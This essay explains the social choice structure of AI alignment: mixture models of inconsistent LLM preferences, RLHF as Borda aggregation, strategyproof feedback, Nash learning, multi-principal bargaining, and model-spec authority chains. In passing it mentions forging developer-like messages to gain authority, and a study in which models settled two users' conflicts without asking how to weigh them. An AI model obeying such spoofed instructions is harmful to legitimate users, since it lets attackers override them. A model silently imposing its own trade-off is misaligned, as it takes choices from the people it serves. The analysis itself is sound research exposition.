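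Alternatively, the model may have several internally consistent orderings and use different ones on different occasions. Suppose that for each question it picked at random one of the three members' rankings from the earlier committee with a majority cycle over plans X, Y and Z. It would choose X over Y two thirds of the time and Y over Z two thirds of the time. One would then expect it to choose X over Z at least as often, but it would do so only one third of the time.

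Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind, called a mixture. For each question it draws one ordering, with a fixed probability for each. That ordering gives items i and j the scores θᵢ and θⱼ, and the probability of choosing i is

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Here α is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks at random. If α is 0.2 and i scores 1 more than j, the probability is 68 per cent.

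The table shows the effective number of orderings for each model and task. The number is 1 if only one ordering is used, 2 if two are used equally often, and about 1.4 if one of two is used 90 per cent of the time. An asterisk marks a fit that Chawla and colleagues consider unreliable.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
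| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

One ordering was enough in 8 of the 28 cases. Gemma 4 had a single ordering for the car dilemmas, one that favored protecting children and pregnant women, but it had about three for jokes. Whether a model looks like one agent therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

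Several orderings from one model can reflect confusion about facts rather than several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one. A model that produces only one ordering may still be consistently wrong.

The mixture usually predicted choices between pairs it had not seen at least as well as a single ordering did, and the gains were largest for car dilemmas and half-lives. But multiple orderings cannot fully explain the cycles, because even where the researchers found only one ordering, the cycles were usually too strong for one noisy ordering to explain. Errors that are related across questions could produce them, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate such errors from multiple orderings. The highest counts of orderings are also uncertain, because the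 mixture allowed at most five and was less accurate with five than with four or fewer in tests on artificial data.

Chawla and colleagues call the model a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that its orderings come from the many authors and annotators whose judgments went into its training. The mathematics describes a simpler process, in which one ordering is drawn by lot to decide each question, as when the members of the committee of three draw lots for the power to decide. There is no bargaining, voting or veto among the orderings. A user who asks once gets an answer from one ordering and cannot tell how often a different one would be drawn.

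A model's average preferences can be stable even if its individual answers vary in this way. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) found that models had consistent preferences, which reliably predicted the advice they gave. The same preferences did not consistently predict how well the models performed tasks, and the study found no evidence that they affected performance on complex agentic tasks. An analyst could therefore use a utility function fitted to a model's stated choices to predict its advice, but would need separate evidence to predict its task performance.

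## What analysis shows about one AI system serving several people

A language model's preferences come partly from people. After a model has learned from ordinary text, its developers usually train it further on the judgments of people who disagree with one another. Since one model has to serve them all, the training method works as a voting rule, even if no one chose it for that purpose. The same problem arises after training when a family or an office shares one assistant.

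### How training turns comparisons into scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, developers show people (called labellers or annotators) two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer y to another answer z with probability

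1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

An answer that scores 1 point more than another should be preferred in 73 per cent of comparisons between the two. The developers set the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and train the language model to give answers with high scores.

This formula treats disagreement as noise around one true ranking. If people want different things, fitting the scores combines their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model combines them by ranking answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the average rate at which it beats the alternatives, which is equivalent to the Borda count on a different scale.

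At the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers with the highest actual win rates get the highest scores.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers x, y, z and the other 40 per cent rank them y, z, x.

| Answer | Beats x | Beats y | Beats z | Borda score |
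|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks y first, although x is the Condorcet winner. With x's score set to 0, the best fit gives y a score of 0.31 and z a score of −1.24. These scores imply that 58 per cent of people prefer y to x, but only 40 per cent do.

Further training can turn this small gap into a large one. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where β is larger if the developers let the model move further from where it started. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the model gives y 51 per cent of the time and x 38 per cent. If β is 10, it gives y 95 per cent of the time.

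It is debatable whether y is the wrong answer. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 per cent of people rank x last, and if each step down the ranking reduces everyone's satisfaction by the same amount, y gives the greatest total satisfaction. Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable, and critics say such answers are bland. But developers may choose between x and y without noticing. Many first replace the individual judgments on each pair of answers with the majority's judgment, to remove what they regard as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and x wins both of its contests.

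Real reward models also depart from the idealised case because one set of parameters has to score every answer to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second, a mistake the Borda count never makes. The parameters that best fit the other comparisons may get this pair wrong.

### Counting the same answer twice

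Borda scores also depend on which alternatives people see. If x and y are the only answers, x wins by 60 per cent to 40. Adding z, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of y that everyone ranks just below y, produces the rankings in the table, and y wins.

Copies can matter even if people like them all equally. If the candidates include four equally good wordings of x, each gets a Borda score of 0.54 and y gets 0.52, so x wins again.

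This is a practical problem because language models generate many wordings of the same answer. How many of them the labellers see depends on how the developers sample them, so whoever picks the candidates has some of the power of an agenda setter.

Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to answers that have close neighbours. If the four wordings of x share the weight of one answer, y wins as before. The guarantee assumes that a small change to an answer barely changes people's preferences, so it would not cover a paraphrase that everyone finds slightly worse. Someone also has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

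### Labellers who misreport their preferences

The 60 per cent can get x by lying. If they report x, z, y instead of x, y, z, the scores become 0.6 for x, 0.4 for y and 0.5 for z. Not all of them need to lie, because y falls behind x once more than a fifth of all labellers rank it last.

But lying is risky if the others respond. If the whole 60 per cent report x, z, y and the 40 per cent then report z, y, x, z wins with a score of 0.7, even though the majority like it least and the minority like it only second best.

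Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage such lies can do. In their model, each of k labellers scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as brevity or detail, using their own weights. Each judges a fixed list of comparisons, with some random error. A strategic labeller judges as if their weights were different, to get a final model that suits them better. The developers want to maximise the labellers' average payoff.

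One of the paper's examples has two labellers and two features. Suppose the features are brevity and detail, and Labeller 1 cares only about brevity while Labeller 2 cares only about detail.

| Answer | Brevity | Detail | Labeller 1's payoff | Labeller 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the model learns to give a. But suppose Labeller 1 pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity. Their reported payoff from a falls to zero. The reported totals are then 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so the model learns to give b. Labeller 1 gains 0.25 and Labeller 2 loses their entire payoff.

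The damage can be worse with more labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing training method, a single strategic labeller can reduce the average payoff to almost zero, even when nearly the maximum was achievable. The labeller does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a method must in general either obey one labeller or choose between two fixed answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues infer that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average payoff, which is 10 per cent for ten labellers. Preventing all manipulation can therefore lower the average payoff almost as much as the manipulation itself would.

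As a compromise, they propose an algorithm that estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy (the model's way of answering) that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Exaggeration has little effect on a median, as with the expert who reported 60 instead of 30. Labellers can still gain a little because the estimates contain errors, but the limit on this gain halves when each labeller judges four times as many comparisons. With many labellers and many comparisons, the average payoff approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, which is doubtful for features like brevity and detail. Developers would also have to record who made each judgment.

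Honesty is easier to achieve if the model only has to choose between two options at a time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers can hold a separate vote on every such question without giving anyone a reason to lie. They can also have the model follow a randomly chosen person on each question, and train a single model to reproduce the average effect of that lottery. Ordinary RLHF already does this if labellers always pick the option they prefer and the training questions match the ones the model later faces. These results don't carry over to x, y and z, because the model must pick one of three answers and a lie about y and z can decide whether x wins.

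A lottery that follows one randomly chosen person's preferences can be very inefficient if a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and runaway-car dilemmas. They didn't find it, and the lottery lost only a limited part of the highest possible total benefit.

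The chatbot data, from 2,387 people, also showed that some people were worse off than if the model had picked its answers at random. This was true under RLHF, under the lottery and even when the model maximised the total. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum payoff removed these harms but lowered the average, mainly because of a few people who would otherwise have fallen below the minimum. Such protection can also reward lying, since Kleine Buening and colleagues show that maximising the lowest payoff is not strategyproof.

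### Nash learning and majority cycles

A reward model gives every answer one score, so it cannot represent a majority cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace it with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

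max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two versions of the model compete to give the answer people prefer. Each version follows a policy, which assigns a probability to each answer. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

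Despite its name, Nash learning has little to do with the Nash bargaining solution. Its players are two versions of a model, and it uses only the rates at which answers beat each other. The bargaining solution is for people, and it requires a measure of how much each would gain over a fallback.

If there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning always picks it. In the 60–40 example it gives x every time, so the 40 per cent always get the answer they like least. It mixes answers only when majorities form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups, each of which cares about only one pair of answers: 30 per cent of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35 per cent prefer 1 to 3, and 35 per cent prefer 3 to 2. An idealised reward model ranks answer 1 highest, so full optimisation produces answer 1 every time. Nash learning gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35, 35 and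 30 per cent. If the first group grows to 36 per cent and the others shrink to 32 per cent each, the reward method switches entirely to answer 2, but the Nash probabilities only shift to 32, 32 and 36 per cent.

Nash learning also has a better worst case than ordinary reward learning. Comparisons do not show how strongly people feel, and the more reliably people pick the answer they like better, the more a slight preference looks like a strong one. Halpern and colleagues represent this reliability by η. They report that when η is large and each person makes one anonymous comparison, every method has cases where the best policy's average payoff is about η/2 times that of the policy the method chooses. Nash learning does no worse than this, while for ordinary reward learning the ratio can be η or more. If η is 20, the worst-case ratio is roughly 10 for Nash learning and at least 20 for ordinary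 reward learning.

People can still manipulate Nash learning by misreporting their preferences. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, it chooses each plan a third of the time. Suppose A values X at 3, Y at 2.5 and Z at 1, which gives A an expected value of 2.17. If A claims to like Y best, Y becomes the Condorcet winner, so the method always chooses it and A gets 2.5. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the method, but adding near-copies can.

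Developers cannot compute the equilibrium exactly for open-ended text, so they approximate it by having the model compete against versions of itself. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a simple form of this training may be unstable and applied a more stable version to language models.

### Principals who expect different things

People who share an AI system may disagree about facts as well as goals. Harsanyi's theorem, which supports maximizing a fixed weighted sum of everyone's utilities, assumes that they agree on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what happens when their probabilities differ.

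In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They don't care about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

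No fixed weights lead to this second policy. A robot that gives Alice between a third and two thirds of the total weight splits every cake, and with more unequal weights it gives every cake to the same person. Critch and Russell prove that for a policy to be Pareto-optimal, the robot must choose each act to maximise

w₁ × P₁ × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂ × EU₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities each principal gave in advance to what the robot has since observed. EU₁ and EU₂ are the utilities each principal would now expect from the act, given their own beliefs. A principal who predicted well gains influence. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 9 to 1. A second observation that favored Alice equally would make the ratio 81 to 1. If the principals agree about all the probabilities, the ratio never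 changes and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

The deal is in effect a bet, and the loser has a reason to back out. Once Bob sees that the cake is red, he gets nothing from the deal, whereas half the cake would be worth 20 to him. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled, and that real principals usually keep some control over their agent.

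If either principal can force an equal split after seeing the cake, the loser always will, and both will again expect only 20. But a smaller bet might still work. Suppose the loser could get only 10 by withdrawing, and has to decide before the robot acts. The robot could then toss a coin to decide whether to give the winner the whole cake or split it equally. The loser would expect 10 from this and have no reason to withdraw, and before seeing the cake both principals would expect 23.5.

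Enforcement matters most when the stakes are high. Critch and Russell hoped that rival nations would agree to share one powerful AI system, instead of racing to build their own, if they were offered better terms. A nation whose weight had fallen to a tenth of the total might well go back to building its own unless the shared system could stop it.

The rule also gives principals a reason to misstate their beliefs. If Alice claims to think red and green equally likely while Bob is honest, and the starting weights stay equal, the robot gives her all of a red cake and half of a green one. Her expectation, based on her true beliefs, rises from 27 to 29. Bob's falls to 18, less than he would get if the robot always split the cake. Critch and Russell exclude such misstatements by assuming that the principals know one another's beliefs.

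### Averaging, bargaining, voting and authority

Some disagreements don't need a collective decision. If two people want different styles of answer to private questions, developers can adapt the model to each. A common rule is needed when one action affects everyone, or when developers train a single model for all users.

The table applies several rules to the 60–40 example. It assumes that people value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, that the fallback is worth 0 to everyone, and that each person counts equally in the bargaining.

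| Rule | Result | Payoff to the 60% | Payoff to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average payoff | y | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | y 80%, x 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| A random person decides | x 60%, y 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| Majority vote or Nash learning | x | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The 60% have authority | x | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The 40% have authority | y | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

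Averaging people's payoffs gets the most total benefit from the system and accounts for how strongly people feel, but it needs a common scale for those payoffs and rewards anyone who exaggerates.

Bargaining gives everyone a reason to take part, because nobody does worse than the fallback. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI systems should aim for the agreement that the affected people would reach under ideal conditions, and uses the Nash bargaining solution as one way to define that agreement. Since real negotiations are slow and expensive, the system would usually simulate one or follow a rule that people had already agreed on. It would choose the method with the largest expected product of gains, minus the resources that method uses.

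That last step is flawed because it makes the choice of method depend on the arbitrary units used to measure each person's utility, though the Nash solution itself does not depend on them. Doubling all of one person's utility numbers doubles the product of gains but leaves the cost unchanged. People can also manipulate bargaining with false claims about costs and with threats that make the fallback worse for others. If the system simulates the negotiation, it may also misjudge what people want.

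Voting requires only that people rank the options, but it doesn't account for how strongly they care, and the same minority can lose every time. With three or more options, people can also sway the result by voting strategically or controlling the agenda.

A fixed order of authority is the approach closest to what AI companies have published. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents a "chain of command" as the way to settle conflicts between objectives. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the order in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer, user. Root rules come from OpenAI, and developers are the businesses that build products on its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. A safety rule that no user or developer can override prohibits the model from helping a user make a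 bomb. But the model will generally make fun of a user who asks it to, because the policy against abuse is only a default.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. Claude should trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that use it, then users, but this ranking isn't strict, and users keep some protections that a business cannot remove.

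Ranking people by authority is predictable and doesn't require a common scale for comparing their preferences. It also gives them no reason to misstate those preferences, because the person at the top gets what they ask for and the others choose among the remaining options. But a higher-ranked person's mild wish overrides a lower-ranked person's urgent need. In the committee of three, for example, putting A first leads to plan M, under which C loses 6.

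People can still cheat by pretending to have more authority than they do, such as by writing a message that looks like a developer's instruction. The order also doesn't settle a conflict between two users of equal rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an early 2025 version, notes that among instructions at the same level, explicit ones beat implicit ones, and then later ones beat earlier ones. Under the second rule, two people who share an assistant would each want to give their instructions last.

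### When nobody chooses the rule

Most people who ask an assistant to settle a disagreement don't tell it which rule to use. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what happens then with three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each task gave the model two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint choice. In one case the ratings, out of 10, were these:

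| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Choosing the option with the highest total rating gives C, but choosing the one that is best for whichever user likes the choice less gives D. Du used 1,200 sets of ratings in which these two rules led to different options. Half were artificial, and half came from real film ratings.

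With no instructions about the rule, the models made a choice at least 93 per cent of the time, usually without first asking how to weigh the two users. The next table shows how often they chose the option with the highest total. In nearly all other cases, they chose the option whose lower rating was highest.

| Model | Artificial, no rule given | Artificial, model told to choose a rule | Films, no rule given | Films, model told to choose a rule |
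|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

The models could apply both rules, since they made no mistakes in 1,500 trials when Du told them which one to use. But two users could get a different result by switching to another model or asking again. When Du repeated the same prompt, the choice changed in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude. An analyst could not describe any of these models as a unified agent with a fixed way of weighing two people's interests.

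When explicitly told to leave the trade-off to the users, the models chose an option in only one of the conflicting cases. They almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach the users wanted. They still usually made a recommendation when both users had the same favourite.

Without such an instruction, models may not detect that information is missing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four somewhat older models on comparing bundles of items, given only a person's ranking of the individual items. That ranking often does not determine which bundle is better. The models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even against a bundle of 20 items, and seldom identified this as an assumption.

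Du's users rated the options honestly, but real users might not. In the example, the first user wants B or D and the second wants C. If the first user gives D a 10 and everything else a 0, D wins under both rules. The second user can secure C in the same way. If both do this, C and D tie on the total and the lower of the two ratings is 0 for every option, so the ratings no longer show that D was acceptable to both.
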